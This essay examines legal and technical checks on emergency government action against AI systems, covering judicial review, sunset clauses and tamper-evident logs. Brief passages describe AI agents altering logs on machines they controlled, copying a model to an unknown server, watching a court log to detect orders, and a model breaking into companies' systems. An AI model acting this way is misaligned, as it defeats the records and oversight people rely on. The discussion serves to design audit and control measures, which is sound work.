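The reply to the charge that judges rubber-stamp requests is partly convincing. Judges clearly change what agencies ask for, and agencies probably prepare better applications when they expect a sceptical reader, which leaves judges fewer to refuse. But the published totals do not distinguish minor modifications, such as a corrected address, from major ones, such as the removal of half the targets. They also do not show how many requests were unjustified. Eight refusals out of 3,036 British hacking requests would be a very good result if only ten requests had been unjustified, but a terrible one if 300 had been.

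A better test would be for independent auditors to compare a sample of approved requests with the agency's own files. The Justice Department's inspector general made this comparison for the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 he reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications. Judges had approved all four because they could not see from the applications what the FBI had left out.

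### Secret hearings and deference

The judges in the Page case heard only from the government. One-sided hearings are normal for warrants, since a suspect who knew about a search would hide the evidence. But they leave the judge dependent on the officials' honesty, and even honest officials may be wrong.

A British case shows how an opposing party can expose false evidence. MI5, the domestic security service, told the courts that it had kept to its policy of never confirming or denying whether a man known as Agent X worked for it. In fact, an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that Agent X did work for MI5. The false evidence came to light because the BBC was a party to the case and had its own record of the conversations. If MI5 had been the only party before them, the judges would have had little reason to doubt its evidence. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner published the results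 of an inquiry in July 2026 in IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026).

Even a body with legal powers of inspection may have trouble getting documents. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. According to the commissioner's office, IPCO, the assessments did not arrive until September 2024.

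One of the two main ways for courts to hear the other side of a secret case is to use a special advocate, the name for a security-cleared lawyer in Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate normally cannot discuss the case with the affected person without permission, which makes it hard to spot an innocent explanation that only that person knows. British courts have eased the problem in some cases by requiring the government to disclose at least the gist of its allegations.

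The American surveillance court uses the second method. Since 2015 it has been able to call on an *amicus curiae* (friend of the court), and it is expected to do so when a case raises a new or significant legal question. An amicus can argue for privacy or explain technology but does not represent the target. Most routine applications go ahead without one, very likely including many that raise difficult questions of fact rather than law.

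When officials ask a court to approve an intrusion into an AI system, the best person to argue against it would often be the developer or the machine's owner. Many large AI companies already have staff with security clearances, and a judge could question one of them by telephone within an hour. If nobody knows who owns the machine, an on-call advocate could represent the owner and ask how officials chose each address on their list, whether anyone had tried to contact the hosting company, and why they needed to copy the whole disk.

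Judges may also weaken their own review through deference, which means giving weight to another person's judgement because that person has more expertise or democratic responsibility. Some deference is sensible, because a judge is unlikely to know better than an intelligence agency whether a foreign government is planning an attack. But officials can stretch this argument to cover ordinary facts that anyone with the right evidence can check, such as whether the hospital's server is infected.

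How closely a judge examines a measure depends partly on the legal test. Britain's commissioners apply the principles courts use to review government decisions, so they examine the minister's reasoning rather than decide the matter afresh. In the *Changji Esquel* case, the American court was much more deferential and asked only whether the department had plainly exceeded its powers. For a break-in, the law could require the judge to be personally satisfied about the machine, the method and the alternatives, and to defer only on predictions about foreign states.

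### What a judge could assess in an AI emergency

Many of the facts in an AI emergency are ones that judges are used to testing. Without knowing how a neural network works, a judge could ask:

- which machines officials want to enter, and who owns them;
- what evidence links each machine to the agent, and who collected it;
- which commands they will run, and what happened when they tested them;
- whether the owner, the developer or the hosting company could do the job instead;
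- which files they will read or copy, and when they will leave.

These questions could stop a careless or abusive request. An official who wanted to search a critic's computer on the pretext of an AI emergency would have to invent evidence about that particular machine and sign a statement that might lead to a prosecution.

A judge would struggle more with the technical evidence. Altered logs could mislead a judge as easily as any other approver, so someone has to compare the logs with records from another company's network or from equipment the agent could not reach.

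Expert help would therefore be most useful if the expert could examine the original data and not just explain the government's summary. Britain partly provides for this through the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Technology Advisory Panel, made up of scientists and engineers from universities, government and industry. Its members take part in inspections of MI5 and other agencies, and commissioners can consult it about a warrant application. But the panel mainly advises on new technology and on less intrusive ways to use the powers. An AI emergency would require a rota of experts who could join a hearing at night and had permission to see the logs.

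The Fable dispute illustrates what experts could settle for a court. Anthropic said that several other models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. An expert with access to those models could have repeated the tests, perhaps within a day, and told a judge whether the claim was true. That would have shown how much the Amazon researchers' example added to the danger, but not whether someone might soon find a worse way past Fable's safeguards. Experts would have had to guess about that, and might well have disagreed.

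The risk of capture applies to experts as well as veto-holders. The court, not the agency that wants the warrant, should choose the expert, and each expert should disclose recent employers and investments. A small retainer would help attract academics, who are less likely to own AI shares, though they may know less about how companies run their systems.

If the expert cannot say whether the danger is real, the judge still has to decide. The judge can compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a mistake, as in the earlier arithmetic, and look for a measure that keeps both small. A judge who is unsure whether an agent has infected a server might let officials cut the server's outside connections for six hours and preserve a sealed copy of its memory, which nobody could open without a second order. If the server belonged to a hospital, cutting its connections could itself be dangerous,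 so the judge would first need to speak to someone who works there.

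## Records that show whether they have been altered

The inspector general could find 17 errors and omissions in the Carter Page applications because the FBI still had the files that contradicted them. Officials who have misused a power have a reason to alter such files before anyone else reads them. A tamper-evident record lets other people detect the change, though it does not stop officials from trying to make it.

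The record of an emergency measure should run from the first request to the end of the measure:

| Entry | What it should hold | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The measure, the model or machines it covers, and the time | The official who wants it |
| Evidence | A digital fingerprint of every file the approvers saw | The official and whoever supplied the files |
| Approvals and refusals | Each answer, with its reasons and time | Each approver |
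| Order | The exact wording, limits and end date | The official who issues it |
| Execution | The commands, the machines and the times | Whoever carries it out and, separately, the equipment's owner |
| Effects | What stopped working, who suffered, what officials copied | The company and the people affected |
| End | Who ended the measure and when, and what happened to the copies | The official and the equipment's owner |

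Refusals need to be recorded because otherwise an official turned down by one judge could take the same request to another and present it as new. The time of each contact needs to be recorded too. The White House and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of their calls before the June order. If both sides had logged each call as it happened, outsiders could probably tell which account was closer to the truth.

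### Fingerprints and chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, the file's hash, which works as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte number (up to 78 digits). Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

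In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash. Suppose a judge allows officials to access 12 servers, but they access 15 and stay for 18 hours. The log records 12, 15 and 18 in that order. A toy hash function starts from 0 and, for each entry, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new number and keeps the last two digits. If an official later changes the first entry from 12 to 15 to hide the three extra servers, the final hash changes from 11 to 58.

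| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Servers the judge allowed | 12 | 15 |
| 2. Servers entered: 15 | 7 × 12 + 15 = 99 | 7 × 15 + 15 = 120, so 20 |
| 3. Hours spent inside: 18 | 7 × 99 + 18 = 711, so 11 | 7 × 20 + 18 = 158, so 58 |

The official did not touch entries 2 and 3, but the last hash has changed from 11 to 58. Anyone who wrote down 11 at the time can tell that the log was altered. With this toy function, the official could easily hide the alteration by also changing entry 2 to 94, which would bring the last hash back to 11. With SHA-256, finding such a second change is infeasible as far as anyone knows.

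An official who controls the whole log can change an old entry, recalculate every later hash and present a new chain that looks intact. A stronger hash function would not prevent this. To detect the change, someone outside the official's control must hold a hash from the original chain to compare with the new one.

### Twenty hashes for a million entries

Checking one entry in a long chain is slow because the checker has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each entry, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains.

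Suppose a log has eight entries, and a company that already holds the root wants proof that entry 3 is among them. The log's keeper sends it entry 3 and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The company then does the following:

1. It hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash for entry 4.
2. It combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
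3. It combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8, which should give the root.

If the result matches the root, entry 3 was in the log. The company has not had to see any other entry.

Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of about a million (2²⁰) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of that size, this second proof needs at most 21 hashes under the rules in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013).

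### Outside witnesses

The keeper of a log periodically signs a short summary, mainly the root and the number of entries. A dishonest keeper could maintain two logs, show one to the court and the other to the inspectors, and sign summaries of both. Each log would pass every test on its own. Outsiders can catch this only if they hold copies of the signed summaries and compare them. If two conflict, the keeper's signatures on both prove the fraud.

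A witness does this checking routinely. It signs a new summary only after verifying that the new log extends the one it signed before, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains. Under the technical specification *tlog cosignature*, users can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before trusting the log.

The quorum should be more than half of the witnesses. If two signatures out of five were enough, the keeper could show one log to two witnesses and a different log to another two, and all four would sign in good faith. With a quorum of three, any two groups large enough to sign would share at least one witness, who would notice the conflict. The witnesses need not see any secret orders, because the summary contains none. A court, a legislature's auditors, a company and a foreign university could all serve as witnesses.

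Websites have relied on public logs of this kind for years. A browser knows that it has reached a bank's real site because the site presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Certificate Transparency, the system that Laurie and his co-authors designed at Google, followed:

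1. The authority submits each certificate to a public log.
2. The log at once returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The website shows the timestamp to the browser, which rejects a certificate that lacks one.
4. Owners of websites watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

Many browsers now require proof from at least two logs before they accept a certificate, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). An authority can still issue a false certificate, but hiding it is much harder because those browsers would reject an unlogged one. The immediate timestamp also suits emergencies, because the official can act as soon as the log issues this commitment to record the order.

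### Sealed orders

A log of website certificates can be public, but publishing an order to enter a hacker's server would warn the hacker. A cryptographic commitment lets a court fix the wording of an order now and reveal it later. The court adds a long random number to the order, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. Once secrecy is no longer needed, it publishes the order and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the wording has not changed. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a lockbox whose contents nobody can read or change until the keyholder opens it in front of others. Orders follow set forms, so without the random number a hacker could hash the likely wordings and look for a match.

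Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, proposed using such tools where the law itself is secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest design, for American court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. Courts often seal these orders temporarily and then forget them, so the secrecy becomes permanent. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement. That same year a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested after forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a romantic interest.

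Under the design, everyone involved posts to a shared public log:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. Such a proof convinces the reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
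3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's posting before it hands over any data. It then posts a commitment to what it supplied and a proof that this was within the order.
4. From time to time, the courts jointly calculate statistics, such as the number of orders sent to Google, without showing each other their own figures.

The forger would have had trouble at the second step, because no judge had posted a commitment for his request to match.

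Frankle and colleagues tested the cryptography by simulating the participants on one 16-core computer with random data. Each proof was 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce. Checking a simple one took a few milliseconds. An agency could also prove that its request matched one of 1,000 orders without saying which, and checking that proof took about a third of a second. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds when 12 appeal courts did the joint calculation for them. Counting how many judges had exceeded a threshold was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests. Running the system across a real network of courts would add delays.

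These speeds would be good enough for an AI emergency. Publishing the commitment takes almost no time, so officials could publish it before they act and add the proof a few minutes later. A sudden entry in the log might still warn someone, including an AI agent that had learned to watch the log. To avoid this, the court could post a commitment every ten minutes, using dummies when it had no order to record, and open the dummies later to show that they were empty.

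Complaints about forgotten seals from Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, inspired the design. MIT CSAIL (2018) reported that he hoped court administrators would embrace it once the "proof of concept becomes reality". No American court appears to have adopted it. *Seldom* (2024) applies a related idea to an anonymity network, a service that hides who is communicating with whom. Authorities can ask to unmask a user, and after a delay a public log shows their requests, the reasons for them and which ones succeeded.

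### False, missing and unread entries

A log can pass every mathematical test and still be misleading, because an official can put a genuine signature on a false entry, which is then preserved permanently. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make entries correspond to real events.

The best remedy for false entries is a second account by someone with different interests. In the surveillance design, a company that receives one request but sees a commitment to a different one can report the agency to the judge. This fails if the company and the agency collude. For that case, Frankle and colleagues suggest only that a judge check the log if the data turns up as evidence in court. Companies usually lose money in a shutdown, so collusion seems less likely there. False entries are a greater danger when officials break into a stranger's machine, because the owner does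 not know there is anything to compare. In that case, the hosting company's traffic records could supply the second account.

Omission is harder to detect, because an event that nobody logged leaves every hash and signature intact. The browser's rule suggests building equipment that works only with a receipt from the log. The agency's hacking tools could check for a receipt before each operation, and data centres could require one before carrying out a disconnection order. These checks need the same legal backing as signature requirements.

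Requiring a log receipt before an order takes effect also lets an attacker block a justified measure by disabling the log. To reduce this risk, the tools that carry out orders could accept a receipt from any of several logs on separate networks. For brief, reversible measures, the law could let officials act first and log the order within an hour.

Entries in a sound log can go unnoticed for more than a year, as happened at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Fina said they were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare became aware of them only in September 2025, after other people had noticed. Cloudflare runs a log itself and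 sells a service that watches for unauthorised certificates. Its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had not switched alerts on for all its domains because they produced too much noise. Staff then misjudged the first two reports sent to the company.

A statute on AI emergencies should require a named reader, such as an inspector's office, to examine each log entry by a deadline, because publishing a log does not make anyone responsible for reading it. The logging system should also automatically alert people when an order affects them or a seal expires, and delaying an alert should require a judge's permission.

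### Logs of what AI agents did

Investigators of an AI incident also depend on the log of the agent's own actions. This log is usually written by the agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 harnesses and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its log in 28 runs, by leaving out the model's reply or inventing a sentence. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because it detects only changes made after the harness has written an entry.

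Some logs are wrong even though nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and showed the logs to three AI models and a panel of people. Two of the models flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs. The third flagged 85 per cent, but also flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered logs. The panel, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs.

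A second log worked far better. Dai and colleagues kept their own record of the traffic between harness and model, outside the harness, and compared the two logs in both directions. In a test with rules they had set in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The result comes from short coding tasks inside a sandbox where the second log recorded everything. If an agent copied its model to an unknown server, the second log would not record the traffic there.

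Zhao (2026) proves the same conclusion in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If an agent's operator can leave out a forbidden action without changing any independent record, no honest test of those records can confirm that the agent obeyed the rules. Showing that it broke them takes less evidence. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. One such delivery in the mail server's log disproves the claim if a complete log of approvals has no match for it. If the approval log for that hour is lost, the delivery doesn't disprove the claim, because a person may still have approved the email.

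Most recent designs for agent logs focus on preventing later changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) covers more of what an emergency inquiry would need, including human approvals, messages between agents and the order of events. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain products. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

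A second log inside OpenAI would have helped the company's own staff investigate the July attack, but outsiders would still have had to trust OpenAI, which supplied the model, ran the agents and operated the test. Hugging Face had the independent records, though the agents might have altered the logs on machines they controlled. If each machine had sent a new hash of its log to an outside witness every few seconds, the agents could still have added false entries, but they could not have secretly changed entries already covered by a hash.

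### What to preserve after a shutdown

Shutting down an AI system can destroy the evidence of what it did. Cutting a machine's power erases its working memory, which may hold the agent's latest instructions, its plans and the passwords it was using. Cloud services often delete temporary machines when a job ends. If it is safe enough, engineers should disconnect the machine from the network, copy its memory and only then turn it off. If disconnecting it wouldn't stop the agent from doing damage, they may have to cut the power and lose the evidence in memory.

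An investigator would need at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, its instructions and the tools it was allowed to use;
- everything that went into and came out of the model, including messages from other agents;
- each tool call, with its details and result;
- the agent's notes and any written reasoning, including plans it rejected;
- network and login records from other companies;
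- the alarms that staff received, and what they did about them.

Much of this list follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also recommends logging how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions. *AUDITA* (2026) adds the random numbers used in a run and a hash of the model. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a run requires the same random numbers and the same model. Even then, differences between machines may change the result. Written reasoning should also be read with caution, because it may not reflect what produced the agent's behaviour.

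A company can preserve a model without the agency seizing or copying it. The company locks the weights away and publishes their hash, and an investigator can later test the model on the company's premises and check that the hash matches. But the company might destroy the weights, and the hash would then show only that they were gone. For the most serious incidents, a court could order a second, encrypted copy and split the key between itself and the company, so that neither could open it alone.

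Preserved evidence will often include private files of people whose machines an agent entered. The permanent log should store only cryptographic commitments to those files, not the files themselves. A court can then order officials to delete the files after an inquiry without breaking the chain.

The law also needs a rule for missing records. If an agency cannot produce a record it had a duty to keep, a court could presume that the record would have counted against the agency, unless the agency shows the loss was innocent. Without such a rule, an official who had exceeded the limits of an order would be better off getting rid of the log than falsifying it.

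## Expiry of emergency authority

Lutnick's open-ended June order would have stayed in force even if he had lost interest in it or left office. An order with an end date lapses unless the officials who want it to continue act before that date.

### Orders, emergencies, statutes and data

Lawmakers can set an end date for four different things, and any of them can outlast the others.

| What expires | Example | What may remain |
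|---|---|---|
| A single order | The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The power to issue the same order again the next day |
| A declared emergency | A president's declaration after a terrorist attack | The statutes that the next declaration would activate |
| The statute that grants the power | Section 702, an American surveillance law | Orders that officials obtained before the statute expired |
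| Data or access gained under an order | Copied weights, a server's files, a working password | Whatever the officials learned or passed on |

Legislators are most likely to overlook the data and credentials that officials keep after their access is meant to end. If a judge lets officials into a server for six hours, they might still have a copy of its disk and a working password years later. The order should therefore set a date for deleting the copies and require login credentials that expire automatically after six hours. Many computer systems already use such credentials.

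An emergency power with an end date expires unless someone renews it, while one without an end date continues until someone stops it. Legislatures are busy and often deadlocked, so this default frequently decides the outcome.

Even the first default achieves little if whoever is responsible for renewals always agrees. Let *T* be the length of each period and *r* the probability of each renewal. The expected total duration is

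*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *r*).

If a measure comes up for renewal once a year and has a 95 per cent chance of being renewed each time, it lasts 20 years on average. Thirty-day periods cut the average to 600 days, and if the reviewer also agrees to renewal only half the time, it drops to 60 days. In practice the chance of renewal may fall as the danger passes, or rise as people get used to the measure.

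### Annual renewal in the United States

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency usually continues in practice until someone stops it, although the Act looks like an example of the first default. An emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). But the president also declares the emergencies, and renewing one takes only a short notice.

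Congress could originally end an emergency by a concurrent resolution of both houses, which does not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) calls the two-thirds majority required to override a veto "effectively insurmountable".

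In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency on the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts. If every senator votes, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of only 34 out of 100. If emergencies lapsed without congressional approval, the president would need a majority in both chambers. The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed such a change, with short expiry periods, in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The change would be compatible with *Chadha*, because Congress would continue an emergency by passing an ordinary law.

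The number of emergencies has grown quickly, from the 30 that the Congressional Research Service counted in February 2019 (Aftergood 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*) to about 40 when Trump returned to office in January 2025 (Little 2025) and 48 in early 2026, by The Preamble's count. Many are narrow sanctions programmes that freeze the property of particular people, so the total is an exaggerated measure of how far the country has departed from normal government. However, Diamond notes that nearly 100 statutory powers have no meaningful condition except a presidential declaration of emergency.

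The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list that runs to June 2026, includes six emergencies from before 2000 that presidents were still renewing. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. Iran released them in January 1981. In *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, Trump (2025) renewed it again, saying that relations had "not yet normalized" and that the two countries were still carrying out agreements from 1981. In March, Trump (2026) also renewed a separate Iran emergency that President Clinton declared in 1995.

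The emergency that President Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is also still in force. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on why the accompanying financial powers became permanent: "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". An official deciding whether to renew an AI shutdown would feel the same pressure, since few people would blame her for continuing it, but many would blame her if she ended it and the model then caused a disaster.

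Emergencies do sometimes end. Congress ended the coronavirus emergency in April 2023 through a resolution that President Biden signed. The Brennan Center lists a few others that presidents appear never to have renewed, including one for the 2009 flu pandemic. The 1995 emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the government treated it as continuing. An end date protects people only if someone refuses to follow an expired order or can get a court to stop officials from enforcing it.

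A president can also use one emergency law to get around the end date in another. American export controls, the basis for the Fable order, used to rest on a statute that expired several times. The Brennan Center lists six emergencies from 1983 to 2001 titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Each let the president keep the controls in force after the statute lapsed. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, but the last of the six emergencies was still in force in June 2026. A sunset clause in an AI shutdown law would need to bar the government from reviving the expired power under a general emergency statute.

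### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about the aftermath of terrorist attacks, proposes making each renewal harder than the last:

1. The executive can act alone for about a week, while the legislature meets and considers the emergency.
2. A simple majority can continue the emergency for about two months.
3. The next two months require 60 per cent of the votes.
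4. Another two months require 70 per cent.
5. Every later two-month extension requires 80 per cent.

In a 100-member senate, continuing the emergency would take 51 votes at first and 80 by the fourth decision, when 21 opponents could end it. The government would need votes from outside its own party, so it would have a reason to show those members good evidence. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which a majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency the first time, but later extensions need 60 per cent.

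Ackerman's critics doubted that votes would protect people when it mattered most. The Senate passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, by 98 votes to one about six weeks after the 2001 attacks, so even an 80 per cent rule would not have stopped it. David Cole objected to what Ackerman would allow during an emergency, particularly the detention of suspects for weeks on evidence too weak for an ordinary arrest. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge questioned whether a constitution can separate emergencies from normal times so neatly.

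Rising majorities also give a small minority a great deal of power. Twenty-one senators could end a necessary measure, or demand an unrelated favour for keeping it. A government could avoid the procedure by persuading a simple majority to put the same powers into permanent law.

For AI, Ackerman's scheme would suit a general emergency better than an order against one model. Public fear after an attack usually fades, and he wanted the powers to fade with it. But a model that can break into hospitals can still do so eight months later, unless its developer has fixed it or the hospitals have improved their defences. Requiring more votes just because time has passed could force officials to release the model. Requiring better evidence at each renewal would make more sense, because investigators have had longer to collect it.

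### Thirty days in Britain and six hours in South Korea

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets much shorter limits than the American law. Ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious harm, for example by disrupting energy supplies or communications, and existing powers are inadequate or too slow. They must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as practicable. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both the Commons and the Lords approve them, and after 30 days even if they do. If Parliament is away, it normally has to return within five days.

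Ministers can make new regulations under the Act when the old ones lapse, but both chambers have to approve them, and the government usually lacks a majority in the Lords. This process is much closer to a real renewal decision than an American president's annual notice.

British ministers have apparently never used these regulations. During the coronavirus pandemic, they relied on older public health law and a new Coronavirus Act. Most of the Act's temporary provisions had a two-year limit, and the Commons voted on them every six months. Ministers had a reasonable case for passing a new law because they had time to do it, but a government that finds one law's deadlines inconvenient may look for another. Any limits on AI shutdowns should therefore apply to every power that officials could use to order one.

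South Korea's constitution sets no time limit on martial law, but it requires the president to lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024. A military decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers entered the Assembly building. Some members climbed over fences to get in, while staff blocked doorways with furniture. At about 1 am, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 am. The Assembly later impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

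A power that continues until someone stops it can thus be safe enough if a simple majority can end it without the president's consent. An American president in Yoon's position could have vetoed the resolution. But the Korean vote needed 151 of the Assembly's 300 members, and it would have failed if soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190 who reached the chamber. An automatic 24-hour limit would not have required anyone to get there, though soldiers would still have had to obey the law.

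The members knew they needed to vote because Yoon had announced martial law on television. A legislature could respond as quickly to the shutdown of a popular AI model, but it could not vote to end a secret intrusion into someone's server, because its members would not know about it. Secret measures therefore need automatic end dates most.

### What happens when a surveillance law is about to expire

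Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. One of the other two, section 215, let the government obtain business records. The government secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and Congress extended it several times before the public found out.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise it. The section was due to expire three weeks later, and supporters of the power needed votes from its critics. The section lapsed for about a day before Congress passed a law that extended it but ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the expanded version of section 215 lapsed again, and Congress did not renew it. The 2015 deadline helped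 the reformers, but earlier deadlines had little effect while the programme was secret.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar history. It lets American agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, with help from American companies. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that the agencies have nearly 350,000 targets a year and can also collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with a target. Reformers want officials to get a court's approval before searching those messages for information about an American. The House rejected this requirement in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. The renewal that passed restricted some searches but also widened the range of companies that must help, so lawmakers can use a deadline to expand a power as well as to limit it.

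That renewal ran until April 2026, and Congress then struggled to agree on another:

- On 17 April the House rejected a five-year renewal and blocked one for 18 months, as Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, describes. Congress extended the law by ten days.
- On 30 April it added another 45 days. The House had already passed a longer renewal with some reforms, but it had no chance in the Senate because Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated bill to ban a government digital currency.
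- On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's bill.
- On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension before leaving for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

The law then expired for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008, but surveillance continued. Court orders from before the lapse let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* explains. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case internet companies refused to cooperate. Some telecommunications companies had suggested before the lapse that they might refuse because of the legal risk,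 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026).

Clayton's testimony shows that some activity under a statute can continue for a time after the statute expires. It does not show that the agencies can do without Section 702, because they were still using it under the old orders. The nine extra months gave Congress time to negotiate but also removed much of the pressure to do so. An AI shutdown statute could let existing orders continue for a few days after it expires, long enough for officials to seek a court's help under ordinary law.

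A deadline can also worsen deliberation. Senator Mark Warner argued in November that Congress could renew Section 702 that year only by attaching it to a larger bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* describes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups objected that members could not easily vote against the defence bill to stop the surveillance provision. An AI shutdown law could avoid this by guaranteeing a separate vote on renewal.

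Legislators also need to know how officials have used the power. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that over 99 per cent of his bureau's searches complied with the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article critical of the programme, cites press reports that a court, in an unpublished ruling, criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging the searches. If so, legislators can learn little about those searches from Patel's figure. Publishing the relevant records a month before each renewal vote, with secret details removed, would make the vote better informed.

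Academic findings on sunset clauses are mixed. In a 2010 study of anti-terrorism laws, John Finn doubted that the clauses bring about the careful debate their supporters promise. In 1990 Richard Kearney surveyed American states whose sunset laws had put end dates on government agencies, so that each agency had to justify its existence. He found that about a third had already repealed or suspended these laws. Some reviews had led states to improve or abolish agencies, but the reviews took a lot of time.

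Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel (2015) studied bills in the U.S. Congress and found that adding a sunset clause made a bill more likely to pass. Legislators who have doubts about a power may accept it more readily if it is temporary. That helps if the power is useful and Congress later reviews it properly. If renewal is almost automatic, the sunset clause mainly helps governments obtain powers that legislators would otherwise have refused.

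Renewal has turned out differently in Britain and Canada. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974. It renewed or replaced the Act until 2000, when it passed a permanent law. In 2007, Canada's House of Commons refused to renew two police powers from 2001, which the police had hardly used. Canada's Parliament brought them back in 2013. These cases do not show what would have happened without an end date, and legislators tend to put end dates on the laws they find most controversial, which makes comparisons with permanent laws difficult.

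### When a shutdown order runs out

Suppose a government shuts down a model for 14 days because the model has been breaking into companies' systems. On the fifteenth day the developer still has not found the cause. If the order lapses, the developer can lawfully restart the model. The developer might still be liable for any damage, but it may be losing customers every day and treat the order's expiry as permission.

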